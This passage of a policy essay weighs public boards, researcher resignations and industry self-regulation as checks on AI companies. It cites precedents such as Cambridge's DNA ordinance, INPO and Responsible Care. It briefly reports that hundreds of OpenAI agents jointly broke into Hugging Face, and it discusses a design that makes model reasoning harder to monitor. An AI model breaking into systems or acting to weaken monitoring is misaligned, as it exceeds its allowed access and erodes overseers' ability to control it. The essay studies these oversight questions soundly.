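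The paper includes a small model of why ethics reviews fail without a veto. In the model, a project passes through six bodies that share responsibility for it, such as a funder, a university and a buyer. Each of the five links between them has a 95% chance of holding, so the enforceable share of responsibility is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13%. On the paper's default values, competition also reduces each institution's restraint to 15% of the maximum. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that even perfect ethics paperwork would prevent only about 2% of the harm.

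The model represents a veto by setting enforcement to 100% and restraint to whatever level the rule requires. It reasonably describes how responsibility gets lost, but it assumes that a veto works, so it can't be evidence that one would. Sahoo and colleagues say researchers still need to study real veto decisions, and warn that hostile groups could capture the committees.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute coordinated, is broader. The coalition behind it met in New Orleans in January and published 33 principles in March. One would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". Another calls for independent oversight with real authority over highly autonomous systems, "not industry self-regulation". The organisers left the AI industry out. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful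 unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that the supporters included trade unions, Christian groups, the conservative Steve Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

Excluding the companies makes it harder for critics to say that the companies wrote the rules for their own benefit. However, Cambridge kept its researchers off the board but still questioned them for months, and so arrived at rules as specific as testing for antibiotic resistance. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has few rules that specific, and it does not explain how anyone would measure public buy-in. A poll on its website found that 69% of respondents agreed with the principle on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. But answers to a survey question are a poor substitute for Cambridge's 75 hours of testimony, and the pollsters were testing the coalition's own wording.

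### Who speaks for everyone

In 1976 Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked, "Why talk just about Cambridge?" People came to Harvard from everywhere, he said, so an escaped organism might threaten the whole world. He wanted to play down the city's special claim, but his remark also raises a serious difficulty for public control, because if everyone is at risk, no single city has the right to accept the risk for the rest.

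The people of Cambridge could reply that they lived nearest to the laboratories and would probably fall ill first. No group has a similar claim when the risk comes from an AI model. A national legislature would represent more people than a city council, but still only a small part of those affected, and no board can honestly claim to speak for humanity. The case for a board has to rest on a more modest principle, that the people who profit from a risk should not be the only judges of it. A panel of randomly chosen citizens would satisfy that principle, unlike a committee of company directors.

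The Cambridge board gives some reason to think that laypeople can oversee technical research. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that scientists as different as George Wald, a prominent critic of the research, and Matthew Meselson praised its work. Some of the board's extra rules were probably unnecessary, but biologists at the time also thought the hazards were much greater than they later judged them to be. An AI board would have a harder job because AI companies keep their plans secret, while the Cambridge researchers could discuss theirs openly. Unless its members had access to unreleased models and to staff who could speak freely, they would mostly be judging what the company chose to show them.

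Many academics objected on principle. *Who Decides Who Decides?*, an essay from the late 1970s, reports that most university teachers believed outsiders should not arbitrarily constrain a field's inquiries. Cambridge mostly regulated how scientists worked and left them free to choose their questions. A ban on developing superintelligence would be a much larger restriction, so its supporters need correspondingly stronger evidence of danger.

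Delay does harm, but public involvement does not always cause delay. The Cambridge process took seven and a half months from the first hearing to the ordinance, with the moratorium in force for much of that time. AIDS activists, however, got drugs to patients sooner. What affected people want depends on whether they fear the new technology or need it, and many people both fear and need AI.

The loudest group can also dominate public bodies. The most prominent AIDS activists were largely white, well-educated gay men, and women and people of colour had to press for attention in both the trials and the movement. In Cambridge, however, the loudest politician wanted a ban and failed to get it.

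The longer-term danger in Cambridge was that residents would lose interest while the companies remained. By 1979 the city committee was losing so many members that its chair expected it to become unable to enforce the rules. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no citizens came to object. In the 1990s the industry's association promoted local ordinances modelled on Cambridge's that left decisions to health boards rather than public hearings. A public board therefore needs staff, a budget and a legal duty to keep meeting after press coverage ends.

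### A design the public has not heard of

In the test case, this view would require a public body to examine the cheaper design before the company could build it. The body's members would hear from the safety staff and the managers, and could ask how much harder the model's reasoning would be to read and what would replace the lost monitoring. They would soon notice that the company would keep the savings from a design whose risk everyone else shared.

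The board would have to be at least national, because a company could avoid a local one by moving. When Cambridge delayed their experiments, biologists went to laboratories in New York and even Britain, and an AI company could move its training more easily. The managers could also still make their argument about the rival unless the same rule covered both companies. The board would need the power to halt work while it deliberates, since the company could otherwise finish the model before the hearings ended. The veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose would not help, because their grounds for using it do not include a design that is merely hard to monitor.

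The public would also have to know there was something to decide. Harvard needed a building permit, but residents learned what the laboratory was for only because worried scientists and a newspaper told them. No law requires an AI company to announce a change to the way its next model computes. The safety staff know about it, but their contracts may forbid them to tell anyone outside the company.

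## The case for leaving and speaking out

Some researchers who lose an argument inside their company resign and tell the public what worries them. They believe that staying would help build something dangerous, and that people will listen to someone who gave up a well-paid job. Colleagues who stay reply that a company becomes more dangerous when its most worried staff leave.

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), calling leaving an organisation "exit" and protesting from within it "voice". One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept losing freight to lorries, even on long routes that should have suited trains. Hirschman thought the lorries were part of the reason the railway did not improve, because the customers who minded the bad service most, and would have complained loudest, had switched to them. Managers may even welcome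 a competitor that takes their most troublesome customers away.

AI researchers can easily leave their jobs, which gives their protests weight while they stay. But if the worried ones keep leaving, the company ends up with staff who rarely complain.

Hirschman also saw that leaving does not protect people from an organisation that harms everyone. A researcher who quits an AI company would still suffer if its models caused a catastrophe, which is a reason to stay and fight. But the worse the organisation gets, the more its critics feel they must stay to prevent even greater harm, so they may never leave. Hirschman was thinking of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts.

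### Bengio's appeal and Coxon's resignation

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, thinks many safety staff are deceiving themselves in a similar way. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he loved his research and could not face the idea that it might do harm.

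Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Companies say they must race because China would otherwise win, or because no rival would use the technology as responsibly. He rejects both reasons because he thinks no company or country is ready to build such AI safely. He also does not expect enough regulation in time, so he asks researchers to use the choice they have over where they work.

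Bengio wants critics who leave to keep working on safety elsewhere. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. This partly answers Hirschman's worry, because the critics would take their skills somewhere useful. But it also means he is recruiting, which he does openly. He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, and an outside laboratory would not normally see a rival's unreleased models.

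Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic a month earlier, on 8 September, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were trying to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes his objection that entering this race was a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wanted anyone who rushed the work of making superintelligence safe to be extraordinarily confident that no better path existed.

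Coxon's departure is easier to defend than Bengio's general advice. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his leaving took labour away from the race. Bengio appeals to people who put safety first, and when they leave, the company loses some of the staff most likely to object.

### What followed, and what Coxon caused

Within days, several researchers who still worked at AI companies spoke publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would "kill us all". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace,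 which Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed.

Members of Congress also responded. The Irish Times reports that senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who rarely agree, were among those who called for investigations and regulation. Representative Ro Khanna described the moment as a "wake-up call" and wanted a federal agency for AI.

Much of this was already under way. "Pacing the Frontier" and the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in both dated from July, and senators had enough reason to worry about AI systems that broke into real companies, whether or not anyone resigned.

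The evidence that Coxon's post caused some of the reaction is strongest among his colleagues. Hubinger and Marks replied to him directly. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before to join METR. He had planned to explain the decision at some point, and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Coxon's resignation was the reason he said more that week. One Anthropic employee told a staff chat that "Jacob took the group chat public". Coxon therefore seems to have changed what people were willing to say in public more than what they believed.

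In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covered his resignation alongside that of Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI and objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Neither set off a wave of statements by colleagues like the one after Coxon's resignation. Sharma's warning was vaguer than Coxon's, but it also came before the Hugging Face break-in and before hundreds of colleagues had signed a public statement. A resignation probably has the most effect when many people already agree with its warning and recent events support it.

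### The case for staying

Hubinger and Marks accepted much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", but admitted that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from present models low, which leaves some time for work inside the company to make a difference. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This fear is a good reason to stay at a company only if the company would act differently from those competitors when caution put it at a disadvantage.

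The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni made a better argument in October, just after OpenAI fired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

The Hugging Face investigation supports them. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which the company had asked to investigate, and he argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. METR's report in late August showed that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together on the attack, and Coxon later said reading it helped persuade him to resign. Without insiders who pressed for the investigation and helped carry it out, Coxon's resignation, the most influential of the year, would have had less evidence behind it.

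OpenAI's experience in 2024 shows the risk of leaving. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left, two of whom the company had reportedly fired for alleged leaks. OpenAI then closed its Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. The critics were already a small minority in November 2023, when the board tried to remove Altman and 95% of staff signed a letter demanding his return. At least four of the eight apparently did not sign.

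However, those critics had accomplished little by staying. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said it was struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all joined OpenAI's safety work later, so the loss was not permanent. Departures seem to do the most harm when the people leaving still have some influence and nobody equally cautious replaces them.

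Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to change Google's decisions before he resigned. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes a campaign that began in January 2026, when he objected to Google selling cloud services to the US Department of Homeland Security, and grew into an effort to stop the classified deal with the Pentagon. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Google signed in April, and Turner left in June. Campaigning before resigning is a sensible way round Hirschman's trap, provided the critic decides in advance which decision would make them leave.

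### The right to speak

Someone who resigns to warn the public needs to be free to talk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, gave up equity in OpenAI so he could criticise the company after leaving. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter demanding a "right to warn". Six of them signed anonymously.

The Hill quotes their argument that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable. They wrote that whistleblowing laws did not help much because they "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks were legal. They asked companies to end agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and protection for staff who published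 confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

In May, a few weeks before the letter, OpenAI released most former employees from agreements not to disparage the company, after the news site Vox revealed that departing staff could lose vested equity if they refused to sign. In July Anthropic said it would not enforce similar terms in some of its severance agreements. The letter's last demand is much harder for a company to accept, since it would let staff decide when a danger justified revealing trade secrets.

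Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism stayed in place for two more years. Kirsch's agreement dated from 2024, the year of the letter. Sofia Liguori, the research engineer whose resignation brought the ban to public attention, told Steinhorn that she had found no clause as restrictive at any other frontier AI company. British law already voids contract terms that would stop legally protected whistleblowing, but according to IBTimes UK, one employee told the Washington Post that an unenforceable ban could still "intimidate people".

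Liguori's concern was different from Coxon's. She had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, and she resigned over Google's military work. HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* recounts that she had considered leaving during maternity leave but stayed another year to organise. She helped arrange a demonstration in February, and when Google announced its Pentagon contract she stopped work for a day, using sick leave and holiday. She now thinks staff should have gone on strike. She also thinks talk of rogue AI distracts from decisions that managers are making now.

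Her departure gave her former colleagues more freedom to speak after they leave, but Google did not change the contracts that made her resign. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, staff told the Post that they still wanted Google to remove the clause from existing agreements because a promise not to enforce it gave them less certainty.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

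Employees who are free to criticise their employer may still be restricted in what they can tell an outside safety expert. Shortly before OpenAI fired him, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he could say so.

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported on Astra's design, and OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. On some of the phones they found Signal chats with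 Greenblatt that were set to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

OpenAI said the dismissed employees had more than once broken "clear policies" on sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It said Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not published details. A research leader wrote in a staff memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

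The researchers deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential information with anyone outside. Their letter said the article had damaged their effort to get companies to agree to limits on designs that are hard to monitor. It also said that OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had followed the rules in place at the time. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from a proposal on monitorability before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Greenblatt also denies being the source.

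They said OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak said it objected to how he had communicated with METR, and Balesni said it thought he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang said it cited her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it nearly a year earlier. She had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

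Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks these reasons were probably pretexts because they were so weak and so different from one another. That is plausible, but a single leak investigation could also have turned up different breaches by different people, and an employer may have legal reasons not to publish what it found. The disappearing messages also make the researchers' denials harder to check. The most important disagreement is over whether the policies were clear at the time, and OpenAI could help settle it by publishing them.

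Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* noted that current staff had not commented on the dismissals. Their silence is consistent with his claim, but they may simply have wanted to stay out of a dispute. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, employees who do not know them have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

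The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. Instead, on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. But the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the arrangements are short pilots without access to the company's internal Slack, and that OpenAI limits whom the assessors may talk to. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

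### Resigning over the design

In the test case, supporters of leaving would tell the safety staff to object first, and to resign publicly if the managers went ahead with the cheaper design. Their threat to leave would probably have the most influence before the decision. Once they had gone, the managers would face fewer objectors. As with a strike, the engineers who knew how to build the design could do more than the safety staff to delay it.

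The staff would also have to decide how much to reveal. They could lawfully say that they had resigned because the company was making its models harder to monitor, but the managers could call this exaggerated, just as Jakub Pachocki called the reports about Astra "confused". A technical description would be more convincing, but it would probably break their confidentiality agreements. It could also show rivals how to save money by copying the design, much as the absence of papers on fission had alerted Soviet physicists. Coxon avoided this problem because his warning was about the whole race, and he could give it without revealing secrets.

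A private disclosure to an outside evaluator would avoid most of these drawbacks if the company permitted it. In October Anthropic promised METR's staff access similar to its own employees', which is more than OpenAI has granted. But Anthropic told its employees not to share some kinds of information with METR, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. The cheaper design changes the architecture, so the safety staff could not tell METR about it even under that agreement.

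## Do self-regulating bodies keep their rules when it costs them?

The safety staff would have less need to strike, resign or brief outsiders if they could count on the company to follow its own safety rules when they cost money. Supporters of expert rule think a field's leaders usually follow the rules, because a scandal would hurt them all. The other camps doubt this, and each wants a different check on the leaders. Chemical companies, nuclear operators, doctors and auditors have all promised to police themselves, and economists and public inquiries have examined how well they did.

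### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, because most Americans did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body of about 180 firms, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

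The codes required companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but a decade later it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. They used a federal database in which American factories have to report their toxic chemical emissions, and followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990. King and Lenox added up each plant's emissions, weighting each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

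Large plants naturally emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year. They scored each plant on the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size, and its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next.

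Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suspected that some firms had joined for the protection of a good reputation and then relaxed. The evidence that membership made firms perform worse is fairly weak, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time. They were more confident that membership had not helped.

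Firms that join may also differ from other firms in ways the data do not show. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by using reasons for joining that are unrelated to the plant under study. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local politicians make Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but nothing changes directly at its plant in Louisiana. Using this method and data on 3,278 plants, the paper estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The method would mislead if the lessons Dow learned in New Jersey also helped it in Louisiana, though the paper's statistical checks did not suggest this was a serious problem.

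The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. A different statistical method also showed a reduction, but less than a quarter as large. Members seem to have kept the rules that also protected themselves. The results for accidents and emissions probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets into the news, whereas steady emissions mostly harm other people.

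From 2005 the association required members to get outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that this had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. Certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the right management procedures, and a company can have those without polluting less.

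Executives of leading firms did press the laggards at industry meetings. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill looked at other industries' safety records and repeated the view that this pressure made the programme succeed, but the emissions data suggest that the pressure was too gentle.

### Nuclear operators and INPO

Pressure from other companies has worked much better in nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by December the American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Utility chief executives sit on its board. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the classic account of INPO's success. As the title suggests, another accident anywhere could have ruined the whole industry, so every utility had an interest in making the worst-run plant safer.

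When the Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO, the institute was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About 20 people worked on each inspection for five to six weeks, including two at the plant. A third were permanent staff and the others were on loan from the industry, though never from the utility under inspection. INPO matched industry salaries, which government inspectorates can seldom do. Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recently called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

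INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed all the grades. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant shutting the plant down. At dinner, in front of the other guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1. It kept its reports confidential because it thought staff would otherwise be less frank with inspectors.

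The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer charged less to cover highly rated plants. A utility that left INPO would have had to show that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever left. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, but INPO had more authority after a review by senior executives.

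INPO faced a harder test at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job, and the company's response did not satisfy them. INPO's concerns eventually prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The other utilities did enforce their rules against one of their own, with serious consequences for it, but only after more than two years and a federal order.

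Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally lets a utility report its own violations, but the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that INPO must make sure the NRC is told if the utility does not report one. A chief executive who ignores INPO therefore risks regulatory action as well as embarrassment in front of colleagues.

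The United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, and its plants now have far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and federal rules also changed after the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough scepticism and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

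Following INPO's rules also tended to be profitable. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 MIT research that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Much of INPO's record is therefore evidence that companies will follow expensive rules that pay for themselves, with Peach Bottom as the main exception.

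INPO's position is now less secure. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, which Nieh has justified by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. If Rees was right that the industry is so strict partly because the NRC is watching, this argument is partly circular.

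### Doctors and their elected council

Since 1858, the General Medical Council (GMC) has decided who may practise as a doctor in Britain. Under a 1978 law, doctors elected most of its members. Colleagues usually dealt privately with a doctor whose work was poor. *Policing the profession?* describes this as "club regulation", which put good relations within the profession first.

People who broke with this custom could suffer for it. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin spent years warning that too many babies were dying after heart surgery, and he eventually moved to Australia. A public inquiry concluded in 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under one had died there between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical hospital of its kind. The GMC did not discipline two of the surgeons and the hospital's chief executive until 1998.

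Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 of his patients. The General Medical Council (GMC) had known since 1976 that he had forged prescriptions to obtain an opioid for himself, but had only sent him a warning letter. Nobody could have predicted the murders from that, but the judge Janet Smith, who led the inquiry into his crimes, also examined how doctors were regulated. Public Finance's *Physicians regulatory body, heal thyself* (2004) called her fifth report "a critical study of the self-regulated doctors' profession". Smith thought that the GMC paid too much attention to doctors' interests, and wanted to end the majority that elected doctors held on its council.

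The GMC had already made some concessions. The *General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2002* cut it to 35 members, but 19 were still elected doctors. The Patients Association complained to The BMJ that 40% lay membership was "not enough". From 2009 the council had 12 doctors and 12 lay members, all appointed. The government later halved both numbers, and the law still forbids a lay majority.

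Doctors were also slow to accept checks on their own competence. In 1999 the GMC voted to make every doctor prove regularly that they were still fit to practise. *Can GPs working in secure environments in England re-license*, a paper about prison doctors, recounts that the original plan relied on a file of completed annual reviews by colleagues. Smith rejected it because it lacked standards and objectivity. The checks began in December 2012, thirteen years after the vote.

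### Auditors reviewing auditors

American accounting firms, like the nuclear utilities, had their competitors inspect them. From 1977 the large audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls every three years, under a Public Oversight Board that the profession paid for. No large firm ever failed a review. In 2001 Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, and gave it a clean report. The result came out within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy that December, by which time Enron's accounts had proved false.

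Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, so a partner who challenged the accounts risked losing a very large client. The reviewers also had reason to be lenient, because there were only five big firms, and one that failed a competitor in a review could expect a hostile review when its own turn came. The nuclear utilities were also tempted to go easy on one another, but their inspectors worked for a permanent body that kept following up, and a plant with a bad grade paid more for its insurance.

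In July 2002 Congress replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Only two of its five members may be accountants, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they examined, although they choose many of the riskier ones. KPMG took the inspections seriously enough that it obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to examine, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

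Two years after creating this board, the government tried self-regulation again in another part of finance. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes a voluntary programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger in their mortgage investments.

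### The AI companies' record

AI companies have often changed their safety frameworks when a rule was becoming expensive to follow. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. That year, Google also dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

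Anthropic's record is mixed. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer covered some insiders with access to the systems holding a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But it applied the rest of the standard to Opus 4 without being sure the model was dangerous enough to require it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its original promise to stop training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Any pause would now depend partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace.

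That argument may well be correct, but a rule with this exception binds a company only while its rivals behave well or lag behind, and the company decides whether they do. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) warn of a related danger, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan identified in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the breach as normal. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are prone to this because they write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. They compare this arrangement to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft that crashed twice within five months. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf.

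In September 2026 the companies' leaders made a more public commitment. In the essay he published after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, supported him. According to The Irish Times, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He wanted such pauses to be routine until the industry had agreed safety standards.

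The newspaper also gave reasons the companies might not act. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public, and people close to the discussions said the companies feared that agreeing to pause would raise antitrust concerns. Chinese companies had also produced competitive models.

By early December there was still no joint limit, although OpenAI had paused some training and held back a model, and Anthropic had delayed its next training run. If the companies' accounts are accurate, this is evidence that companies sometimes give something up for safety. But each company chose the length of its own pause, outsiders cannot tell how much time it lost, and the industry kept releasing new models.

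The promises to outside evaluators are easier to check. Both companies gave evaluators less than full access, restricting what they could learn. Outside scrutiny still had some effect in October, when METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents and the company extended that monitoring.

### What the nuclear operators had

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have nothing to gain from being lenient. The NRC filled this role for INPO. Responsible Care had no equivalent, and the GMC and the accountants got outsiders with real influence only after a scandal.

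AI has few informed outsiders because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them, so most of the experts work for the companies. INPO solved the same problem by borrowing engineers from competing nuclear plants. AI companies would find that much harder to accept because a company's architecture is one of its most valuable secrets, while reactors came in a few well-known designs. The Deepwater Horizon commission noted a similar obstacle to an INPO for oil companies, which feared that inspectors would reveal their technology to competitors.

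The government could make AI companies take inspectors seriously, but it has no permanent arrangement for doing so. When INPO's inspectors met resistance at Peach Bottom, they could turn to an agency with the power to close the plant. METR can publish its findings as far as its agreements with the companies allow. No American agency is responsible for stopping training when a company breaks its own safety framework, although the government showed in the summer of 2026 that it can interrupt the use of a model through export controls. No insurer refuses to cover AI developers that lack independent oversight.

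AI companies share one of INPO's advantages, because there are few of them and a disaster at one would harm the others. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, politicians called for rules for the entire industry. But in 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. When a rival has an accident, an AI company can lose some public trust and still gain the rival's customers, so it has less reason to help the rival improve.

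Good safety work is often profitable in AI, as it was in nuclear power, because customers do not want a model that deletes their files or breaks into other companies. Monitorability is different because the cheaper design in the test case would save money from the first day, and the model would keep working normally while its reasoning became harder to read. The company would have about as little reason to reject that design as the members of Responsible Care had to cut their emissions.

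## Do codes of ethics change conduct?

Even if an AI company has little reason of its own to reject the cheaper design, its engineers might refuse to build it because their profession's code forbids it. This only works if codes affect what people do when their employer wants something else. The evidence on whether they do comes from a few experiments, and from engineers and psychologists who tried to hold their professions to a code.

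### An experiment with the ACM code

The ACM intends its code of ethics to guide decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

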